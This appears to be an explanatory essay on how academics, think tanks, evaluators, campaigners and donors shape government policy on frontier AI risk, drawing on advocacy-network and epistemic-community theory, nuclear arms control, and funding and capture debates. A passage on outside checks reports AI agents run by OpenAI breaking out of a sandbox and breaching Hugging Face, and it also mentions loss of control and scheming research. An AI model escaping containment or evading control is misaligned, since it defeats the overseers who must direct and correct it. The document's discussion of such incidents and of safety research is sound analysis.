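# How outside experts and NGOs influence governments on frontier AI risk

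## Who the outsiders are and how scholars explain their influence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Since about 2023, governments have routinely dealt with the risks of these systems through summits, legislative testimony and regulation. Much of what officials know about the subject comes from people who work for neither the state nor the companies. University researchers, think tanks, testing organisations and campaign groups write briefings, test models, help draft bills and warn the public, but they have no power to make the decisions. Political scientists have studied such influence for decades, mostly in fields such as human rights, whaling, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons. Their theories explain much of what happens with AI, though they fit frontier AI less well in some places.

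### Why governments look outside

In the past, governments usually hired specialists to deal with hard technical problems. The political scientist Peter M. Haas (1992) reports in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on experts and diplomacy, that the United States government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. He also reports that the number of independent countries grew from 70 around 1950 to 140 by 1975, while their ministries grew from 850 to 2,500 in total.

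Hiring experts helps governments less with frontier AI, because private companies hold the knowledge. A company that trains a model knows what data went into it, how it behaved in internal tests and what stronger models are coming next. Officials see only what the company publishes or agrees to show them, unless a law requires more. Specialists who could interpret that material can earn far more in industry than in any civil service. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023 to build this expertise within government, and the United States set up a similar body. Most ministries and nearly all legislators lack such expertise and need someone to explain what a test result means. The companies will gladly do so, but they have a financial interest in the answer.

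### The kinds of outsider

An outsider is a person or organisation that seeks to inform or change policy and is part of neither the government nor a frontier AI company.

Academics bring reputations they earned before taking any position on policy. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the founders of modern machine learning, chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review written for governments. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and has spent years arguing for regulation.

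Think tanks such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain turn research into memos, briefings and draft rules. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, divides this work into clarifying the problem, identifying who could act on it and with what means, and proposing what they should do. At the time of the review, the field had produced much more organised writing on the problem than on concrete proposals, which is a difficulty for officials who need a text to give a minister.

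Model evaluators run structured tests, called evaluations, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The best known are METR in California and Apollo Research in London. Evaluators produce evidence that think tanks cannot, but their most informative work requires access that only the AI companies can grant.

Campaign groups press for a particular outcome. The Future of Life Institute organises open letters and lobbies for binding rules, and PauseAI wants governments to halt the training of more powerful systems. Other campaigners reject that agenda. The Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, works on discrimination by systems already in use, and many AI ethics critics think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from such harms.

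Some outsiders are former company staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and then published forecasts and warnings about AI. Former staff know how a company makes decisions, but their knowledge dates quickly and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. The categories of outsider also overlap. Helen Toner, a researcher at the Georgetown centre, sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

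Company lobbyists may meet the same officials as outside experts and NGOs and bring similar papers, but they answer to clients whose profits depend on the rule under discussion. They may work for a frontier company or for a trade association, such as TechNet, that represents technology firms. They also have first-hand information about the product and enough staff to attend every meeting, which outsiders mostly lack.

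The distinction between NGOs and businesses has blurred. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, reviewed two decades of research and found that corporations, consultancies and private law firms have taken up advocacy, with money and professional networks that few NGOs can match. NGOs have meanwhile become more like businesses. They spend more time on administration and tend to moderate their demands to keep funders and access. Outsiders in AI also have backers, and critics question their independence.

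### Advocacy networks

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) is the standard account of how campaigners without formal power influence governments. Keck and Sikkink studied advocacy networks, in which groups and individuals, often in several countries, share values and exchange information to change what governments do. They drew mainly on campaigns over human rights in Latin America, the environment and violence against women, and sorted the networks' tactics into four kinds of politics.

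Information politics means gaining influence by quickly producing credible, usable information and putting it where it will have the most effect. A network gains attention because it can supply facts that a government lacks or would rather not collect. It usually pairs statistics with testimony from someone who was harmed, since statistics alone seldom persuade legislators.

Symbolic politics means using an event, an image or a person to help people understand a distant situation. The 1973 coup in Chile worked this way for many people who then took up human rights work, and so did the 1992 Nobel Peace Prize awarded to Rigoberta Menchú, a Maya activist from Guatemala.

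In leverage politics, a weak group finds a strong ally who can act where the group cannot. The leverage is material if the ally can withhold aid, loans or trade. The leverage is moral if the penalty is public exposure, which works only on governments that care what others think of them.

In accountability politics, a network compares a government's conduct with the commitments it has made in public. For example, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki accords in 1975, probably thinking it would lose little by accepting their human rights clauses. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record Soviet violations.

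Keck and Sikkink's best-known idea, the boomerang pattern, combines several of these. A group that cannot get a hearing from its own government sends information to allies abroad. The allies lobby their own governments, and sometimes an international organisation, which then press the first government. The model case is Argentina under the military junta that took power in 1976. Relatives of people abducted by the security forces could get nothing from the courts, so they and local human rights groups passed names and testimony to Amnesty International and to contacts in Washington. The United States cut military aid and later held up export financing. The junta agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which visited in 1979.

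Later scholars have found the boomerang model dated. It places the blocked group in the global South and its powerful ally in the North. *From Transnational to Transcalar*, published in E-International Relations, argues that this reflected the central role of Northern NGOs in the 1990s. Southern groups now lead much of the new advocacy, and the model's assumption made it hard for researchers to notice them. Governments have also learned to obstruct the links between domestic groups and foreign allies. Hall and colleagues report that 130 countries have restricted NGOs' access to foreign funding. Many digital campaign organisations don't go through foreign allies at all and instead mobilise their members to pressure politicians at home.

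Keck and Sikkink found that networks campaign most easily on two kinds of issue. One is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain leads to whoever is responsible. Torture fits well because there is a victim, an act and an officer who gave the order. Poverty may kill more people, but it fits badly because campaigners can't point to a person who caused it. The other kind is legal equality of opportunity, as in the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

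### Epistemic communities

Haas was interested in a different source of influence, the authority of people whom officials believe to know something. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts whom officials consult under uncertainty, and Haas defined it by four features:

- shared normative beliefs, which give the members a reason to act;
- shared causal beliefs about what produces the problem and how policies would affect it;
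- shared notions of validity, meaning their own common standards for weighing and accepting evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, to which they direct their professional skill because they think people will be better off for it.

The members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must have the whole set of characteristics, as Haas's comparison with other groups shows.

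| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods but disagree about what is good. Keynesian economists who work together on a programme of reform could be an epistemic community. Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Officials can use this difference to tell the two apart. In the dispute over whaling, the whale scientists were the epistemic community, the whaling industry's managers were an economic interest group, and the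 environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

Their power comes from uncertainty. Haas uses the political scientist Alexander George's definition, under which decision-makers face uncertainty when they lack either adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to judge where different courses of action would lead. In ordinary times, politicians know who their allies are and which choices help them keep power, and agencies have their routines. A shock or a poorly understood problem disrupts both. Politicians may then not know what the government's interests are, let alone how to pursue them. They need experts to interpret how some physical or social process works, because raw data and guesses about other people's intentions won't help much.

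These experts can explain causes and likely results to the people who consult them, trace how one problem affects another, and help a state or faction work out what it wants. They also help write the policy, and they narrow the choice before politicians make it by ruling out options that would not work under their account of the causes. If they get posts in ministries or international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

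Haas acknowledged that leaders may call in experts to justify a decision they have already made, and may blame the experts if it goes wrong. Leaders may also cite uncertain probabilities as a reason to wait until a successor has to deal with the problem. Haas cites earlier studies of science policy that found scientists had only a slight and short-lived influence on American policy and regulation. An epistemic community supplies knowledge that its members agree on, but that knowledge can turn out to be wrong. Haas's theory concerns the community's political influence rather than the accuracy of its knowledge.

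### Nuclear arms control as a test case

Both theories can be applied to the history of nuclear arms control during the Cold War. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how a group of American scientists and strategists developed the idea of arms control, and how it reached the Soviet Union and ended up in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

Some of the group were physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories, especially the Manhattan Project and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Others were economists and mathematicians, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the air force funded. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling brought in game theory, the mathematics of choices that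 depend on what an opponent chooses.

The resulting argument was that two nuclear rivals are in most danger when either could gain by striking first. If each side's weapons can survive an attack and hit back, neither gains by striking first, so both have an interest in keeping things that way, however much they dislike each other. The number of weapons therefore matters less than their type, and defending one's own cities can be dangerous, because an opponent who fears losing the power to retaliate will build more missiles, or may fire early in a crisis. Arms control in this sense was a rival to both disarmament and the pursuit of superiority. Many people found the reasoning perverse. By Adler's account, most senior officers thought it odd, since it seemed to imply that Soviet forces should be spared and American cities perhaps left open to attack.

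Adler explains the rest as a kind of evolution, in which a government selects one of several ideas and that idea then spreads and persists. The community gained access to power early. President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, included the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner had just directed the staff of an official study of civil defence, which convinced him that no defensive effort could prevent an enormous loss of life. He later became President Kennedy's science adviser. By the late 1960s the American government had adopted the community's ideas as its basis for negotiating.

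Persuading the Soviet government took longer. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, private gatherings on nuclear dangers that began in 1957, and at an official conference in Geneva in late 1958 on how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western participants at Geneva often expected to win over the Eastern participants by logical argument, but the conference ended in deadlock. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that limited each to two missile defence sites.

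Haas's conditions fit this history well. Nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had no experience to go on, and Adler argues that they relied on abstract models instead. The conditions fit less well on agreement among the experts. Adler describes the community as a collection of factions united mainly by opposition to their intellectual rivals, and some of the scientists wanted disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. It seems they only needed to agree on what to do next.

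Keck and Sikkink's theory applies to different people. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, was the main American peace organisation of the period. Its vision of peace was quite unlike Schelling's, though Adler notes that it sometimes helped the arms controllers. Its strongest issue was fallout from nuclear tests. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth and measured the radioactive strontium in them. This was both information politics and symbolic politics, because it showed bodily harm to children with a short causal chain back to the governments that exploded the bombs. Eisenhower had not been drawn to halting tests, but protest at home and abroad made it a higher priority for him. The treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere followed in 1963, under Kennedy. Accountability politics came later, when the Reagan administration reinterpreted the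 ABM Treaty in 1985 to make room for new missile defences, and Senator Sam Nunn and arms control groups held it to the meaning that the Senate had approved in 1972.

The boomerang model explains much less here. Soviet scientists did not ask Washington to pressure Moscow for them, and the American strategists had little need for foreign allies because their own government was already listening to them.

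The extent of the experts' influence on the 1972 treaty is debatable. American leaders had other reasons to want arms control, including Germany's unsettled future and the spread of nuclear technology to more countries. Soviet leaders may simply have feared that the Americans would build a better missile defence. Adler's account is most convincing on the treaty's terms. The strategists' theory explains why two rivals promised to leave most of their territory undefended, which a wish to calm the Cold War would not explain.

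Some people who worry about AI have read Adler as a guide to action. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied much of the early money and staff for work on AI risk. A post on a forum for effective altruists, titled *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and likens the arms controllers to effective altruists. The comparison is slightly flattering, because Adler's scientists had built weapons and radar for the state during a war, and the government sought them out.

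### Who decides which causes get taken up

Both theories deal more with causes that gained attention than with those that never did. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied the neglected causes. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she described a puzzle about autonomous weapons, machines that would select and attack targets without a human decision. A few specialists had been lobbying human rights and disarmament organisations about these weapons since the mid-2000s, but the organisations, including Human Rights Watch, paid little attention. In 2012 Human Rights Watch took the lead in campaigning on the issue. Organisations that had avoided the subject for years then readily joined the campaign, and governments were soon holding talks.

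The weapons had not changed enough to account for this. Carpenter argues that a few central organisations, which the rest of the network looks to for cues, decide which issues the network adopts. Someone with a new cause has to win over one of these hubs. E-International Relations' *Review* of her book *"Lost" Causes* points out that this corrects earlier writing, which often treated campaigners as free agents of equal power. Besides the merits of a cause, a hub considers who is bringing the issue, which other issues it touches and whether it suits the organisation's culture. Carpenter followed opponents of infant male circumcision, who framed their cause as one of bodily integrity and got almost nowhere with the large human rights organisations.

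Individual campaigners matter as well as organisations, because they change employers. People who have worked together on one treaty carry their contacts and methods to the next, and they compete for control of an issue as other professionals compete for clients. Whether individuals or organisations matter more, silence from the leading NGOs is weak evidence that a problem is minor, and a crowded campaign may reflect one organisation's decision rather than many independent judgements.

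### Where frontier AI fits badly

Outsiders working on frontier AI focus most on the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This risk is a poor subject for a campaign under Keck and Sikkink's conditions. The main harm lies in the future and its victims might be anyone, so no one can testify to having suffered it. The causal chain runs from a training decision through a model's capabilities and release to a later failure of oversight, and experts dispute every link.

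Nearer harms are much easier to campaign on. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition system wrongly matched his photograph. The case has a named victim, a short causal chain and a question of legal equality. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit by restricting how its police use the technology. AI ethics critics can draw on many such cases, which gives them an advantage regardless of which dangers are larger.

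Campaigners can still take up a cause when the harm lies in the future. Carpenter points out that those who took up autonomous weapons wanted to ban something that did not yet exist and that the public had barely heard of. But anyone can picture a machine shooting a person, whereas loss of control has no equally simple image that its own experts would accept as accurate.

Haas's theory applies better to a danger that no one can see, and the ozone layer was one of his main examples. Uncertainty about AI is deep and governments want advice, but recognised authorities disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. Haas observed that when experts split into factions and the evidence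 is ambiguous, political merits tend to settle an issue more than technical ones.

AI researchers also have few shared standards of proof. *Advanced AI Governance* reports pervasive disagreement over which technical approaches could produce advanced AI at all, and notes that a significant part of the field's key work is unpublished, so other experts cannot check it. AI researchers as a whole do not form an epistemic community, though outsiders who share both a fear of catastrophe and a policy programme may well form one.

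The factions Adler describes suggest that experts can influence governments even when they disagree with each other. People who disagree about the chance of extinction could still agree that companies should test their models and report serious accidents, much as advocates of disarmament once settled for arms control. But the arms controllers had an easier task in one respect, because the weapons they wanted to limit belonged to governments, which could trade them away in negotiations. Frontier models belong to companies, which also employ many of the people best able to judge the risk.

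## Earning credibility through expertise and independence

An official who wants a second opinion on a frontier model usually has to rely on a stranger whose work they cannot check. Suppose one researcher tells a ministry that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another says the model adds little to what a search engine already offers. Nobody in the ministry can rerun the tests, and perhaps nobody there can follow the papers. But officials can still find out what each researcher wants, what each gave up by speaking, who else has looked at the evidence, and what each would lose by being wrong.

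### Four reasons to believe a stranger

Political scientists have studied the credibility of NGOs mostly by looking at charities and monitoring groups. The main work is *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs*, a book edited by Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein. Its opening chapter, *Beyond virtue* (2012), begins with the fact that the public believes NGOs largely because it thinks they are good. Donors and shoppers rarely see the factory, the election or the famine, so they rely on the NGO's own account of its work. Many NGOs have also grown into large organisations with the ordinary faults of bureaucracies, so a reputation for virtue may not be enough.

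In another chapter, *Why believe international election monitors?* (2012), Susan Hyde applies the book's answer to election observers. An audience is more likely to believe a monitor if any of these conditions holds:

- the audience thinks the monitor shares its interests;
- the monitor, or the government it is watching, has made a visible and costly effort;
- the monitor would pay a penalty for misrepresenting what it saw;
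- someone outside can verify the report.

Shared interests are hard to establish because people can lie about what they want. The other conditions work even on an audience that suspects the monitor of bad faith. A demanding effort is informative when an insincere group would find it too hard to match. Penalties and outside checks make lying unlikely to benefit the monitor, whatever its motives.

The book's cases show groups using these conditions on purpose. Rugmark, which certified hand-woven rugs, had trouble showing shoppers the effect of its work, so it also built schools, which anyone could see. A rival label called Kaleen, which manufacturers sponsored or controlled, struggled to win consumers' support. The concluding chapter, *Credibility and compromises* (2012), mentions election monitors from authoritarian countries who certify every election, however corrupt. They have little influence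 with people who promote democracy, because a verdict that never varies carries no information. An AI evaluator that found every model dangerous, or every model safe, would have the same problem.

### Credentials that carry weight in AI

Scientific prizes get outside experts a hearing. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and few ministers would refuse to meet him. The Nobel committee assessed research he had done decades earlier, not his views on whether AI could cause human extinction. Hinton and Yann LeCun share a Turing Award but disagree about that risk, so an official can treat a prize as good evidence that someone understands how AI systems work, but as weak evidence about what the systems will do.

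People who have worked at an AI company know things that officials don't, and giving up money to leave can also show that they are sincere. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. Other former staff keep their shares and so still gain when the company does well. People who have never worked at an AI company may also be giving up higher pay. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recruits from the same small group of people as the companies. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company.

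These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity but no evidence of accuracy, because people have given up fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false.

Predictions help more with accuracy, provided the forecaster publishes them with a date and in terms that others can score. A wrong forecast then does some damage to its author's reputation, which is the penalty in Hyde's list. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of what he expected up to 2026, and anyone can compare it with what happened. Berger concedes in his letter that people who expected very rapid progress have been much more accurate than he was. He adds that models have reached benchmarks much faster than predicted by most domain experts or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. This supports those who gave early warnings, though it comes from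 an organisation that paid many of them. It also concerns what AI systems can do, and someone may forecast that correctly but be wrong about whether the systems will escape control.

Published methods let rivals check a result, but in AI outsiders can often repeat a test only on a model that is on sale, not on one that the company has kept to itself. The alternative is for the company to let outsiders in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on containing AI systems that might try to evade control. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Officials who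 read their findings get a real outside check, because OpenAI does not pay the investigators' salaries. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and they depended on the access it gave them.

Some outsiders refuse industry money. METR, for instance, has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes an evaluator's most obvious reason to please a company. But the evaluator then needs other funding, and a few donors fund much of the work in this field.

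### Who pays the outsiders

Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025. Most of the grantmaker's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including malaria, housing and farm animal welfare. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Its spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, and it also funds AI policy work.

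Coefficient Giving also funds training. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer project that students had started at Stanford. The project became the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, admits between 4 and 7 percent of applicants, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger writes that alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. An official who asks a government institute to check an outsider's claim may therefore reach someone whose training the same donor helped fund.

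The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller and distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Twelve people advised him in the 2025 round, and the fund expected to pay out $34.92 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Each adviser estimates numerically how much good a further dollar would do at each organisation. The fund combines these estimates with Tallinn's own and publishes the resulting list of recipients and amounts in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This is more than many foundations disclose, though readers still have to look up what else Tallinn owns.

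Both donors have owned part of Anthropic, a frontier AI company. Tallinn led its first large investment round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026 and had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also gave heavily to work on AI risk, had invested $500 million in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

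Such shares could bias a donor either way. Rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals might raise the value of the shares, while rules that slowed every frontier company would probably lower it. Even a donor who plans to give away all the proceeds has a reason to care about the price, because a higher price pays for more grants.

There are personal ties as well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports these links and says that another Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 post explaining why he had come to identify as an effective altruist. It also says the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement.

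More of the money is likely to come from AI wealth in future. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, it would come to nearly $40 billion. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), an interview with Berger, Semafor's Ben Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new money, alongside the OpenAI Foundation.

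TNW concludes that if the budget for scrutinising AI companies comes from shares in those companies, a fall in the share price would cut the budget when scrutiny might matter most. This concern is mostly about the future, since the Facebook fortune has supplied most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away. But a researcher who hopes for a grant next year may already be thinking about who will fund it.

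### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when policy is made to serve a special interest instead of the public, through pressure, dependence or a shared outlook. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He blamed the company for much of the rush by American states to regulate AI, which he thought was hurting start-ups.

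Other critics extend the charge from the company to the donors. They say a handful of wealthy effective altruists fund the research that describes the danger, the groups that help write the bills, the fellows who work in congressional offices and some of the journalists who cover the subject. In these critics' view, officials who hear the same warning from all of these people mistake them for independent voices. The critics add that the resulting rules protect established companies, including one in which the donors hold shares, because compliance is expensive. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, treats Coefficient Giving as part of a wider Moskovitz grantmaking network. It notes that Tuna formed another nonprofit, Open Philanthropy Advisors, at the end of 2024, and that the announcement of Coefficient Giving's new name did not mention it.

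The critics are mostly right about where the money goes, as the funders' own publications confirm, but their account of the motive is weaker. Coefficient Giving began funding work on AI risk in 2015, about six years before Anthropic existed, so the donors' concern cannot have started with the shares. That doesn't fully answer the critics, because people can hold a sincere belief and later profit from it. Berger told Smith that "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also argued that philanthropy has a natural role because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves, and said that the people it trains could later work for regulators. Berger presents that as a public service, but a critic could cite it as proof of capture.

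Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, so officials should ask about his interests too.

The best evidence on how capture might work in AI policy comes from interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues carried out in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The version of capture that Sacks described goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms may welcome strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires that a policy go against the public interest and result from industry's influence on policymakers, so successful lobbying for weak rules can count too. Useful advice from industry doesn't count, and neither does a bad policy that industry had no part in.

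The research team held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people in civil society, mostly at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Two members of the team coded the transcripts separately.

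| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
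| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' regard for prestigious people and firms | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage, which then influences officials | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially self-serving ones from companies.

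The interviewer supplied the list of channels, so the counts show which ones people recognised and may overstate how many people would have mentioned each one unprompted. A channel that 15 people named is not necessarily stronger than one that seven named. The sample leaves out current staff of the main AI developers, who might have defended themselves, and includes grantmakers at a technology-focused foundation. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which received large grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023. These limitations don't discredit the study, but a follower of Sacks would point them out.

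Academic capture can come from donors as easily as from companies. A think tank that lives on one foundation's grants will tend to study what the foundation finds interesting, even if nobody tells it what to conclude. Donors also find it hard to judge how good an organisation is, which gives the organisation a reason to pursue visible short-term successes. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work, and more technical expertise inside government so that officials depend less on outsiders.

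### A closed culture

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a different criticism with four colleagues in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and discussed it in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Ahmed and her colleagues focused less on who profits than on how people in AI safety form their beliefs. They described the field as an epistemic community in roughly Haas's sense, but asked whether its knowledge justifies its influence.

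Ahmed and colleagues examined four practices that hold the community together. It recruits through online forums and career advice, forecasts when powerful AI will arrive, writes research papers, and runs prize competitions. Each practice supports the others. A student might read about extinction risk on a forum, get advice from an affiliated career service, take a job at an AI company, and then write papers that other forum members read and cite. The student never has to persuade anyone who started out unconvinced. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that moral convictions and claims of fact have fused in this culture. They also conclude that officials need to understand the culture before they can judge the claims, though their argument doesn't show that the claims are false.

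Reporting from inside the field supports much of this description. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces METR's connections. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. The article describes researchers who share offices, houses and partners in a few cities. It reports a complaint from academics in natural language processing that newcomers from AI safety ignore the existing literature and rediscover its methods. It also cites a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems appear to deceive people in pursuit of hidden aims, to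 research on ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what their chimpanzees did.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, according to a disclosure in the article. By Hyde's reasoning, this makes the criticism more credible, because publishing it could hurt Transformer.

People in the field reply that they had little choice. For years most academics dismissed the subject as fringe, so the few who took it seriously talked to one another. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in a poor state, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots often enough that one leading conference issued a statement condemning the practice. The forum discussions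 can also be quicker and more detailed than anything a journal would provide.

These are fair reasons for skipping journals, but not for relying on the author's own circle to comment on a draft. An organisation with enough money could pay sceptics to look for mistakes. Open Philanthropy tried something similar in 2023, with an essay contest for arguments that might change its mind about AI risk. Ahmed and colleagues see such contests as one of the practices that bind the community together. Although the funder set the question and awarded the money, a contest can still reveal an error that nobody inside had noticed.

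The dispute shows a weakness in a standard way to earn trust. Hyde found that election monitors gain credibility by joining a community of similar organisations and agreeing on best practice. Membership reassures an audience if the other members would expose a monitor that did careless work. But if the members share a donor and socialise together, an official who consults three of them may not be getting three independent opinions.

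### Present harms and the split with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics object to what the network leaves out. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that promise safe AI. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety failures and called for independent audits. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could pass either standard and fail the other. Wang asks whom safety is for, and argues that when campaigners against extinction speak for all of humanity, it becomes easy to overlook people whom automated systems already treat unjustly, such as women and racial minorities rejected by hiring software.

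Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the term distraction argument for the complaint that future catastrophe draws attention, money and talent away from such people. In their account, the result is "deferred justice", with fairness postponed until the hypothetical danger has passed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, similarly argue that speculation about existential risk hampers the regulation of harms that AI is already causing. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how society builds AI into its institutions.

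Safety researchers have several answers. One is that extinction would kill marginalised people along with everyone else. Berger defends unusual causes in general by arguing that philanthropists should fund causes that others don't, and when Coefficient Giving started, very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the dangers of rapid progress in AI. That argument was stronger in 2015 than it is now, when one grantmaker gives $157 million a year to technical safety. Some engineers also make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that demands for justice or inclusion are often too general to build into a model.

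In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) attribute part of the quarrel to how the field describes itself. On the simplest definition, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which would include work on biased hiring software as much as work on loss of control. They show that people in the field often speak as though its scope were narrower.

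The depth of the split among researchers is partly measurable. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, based on their papers. Their co-author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

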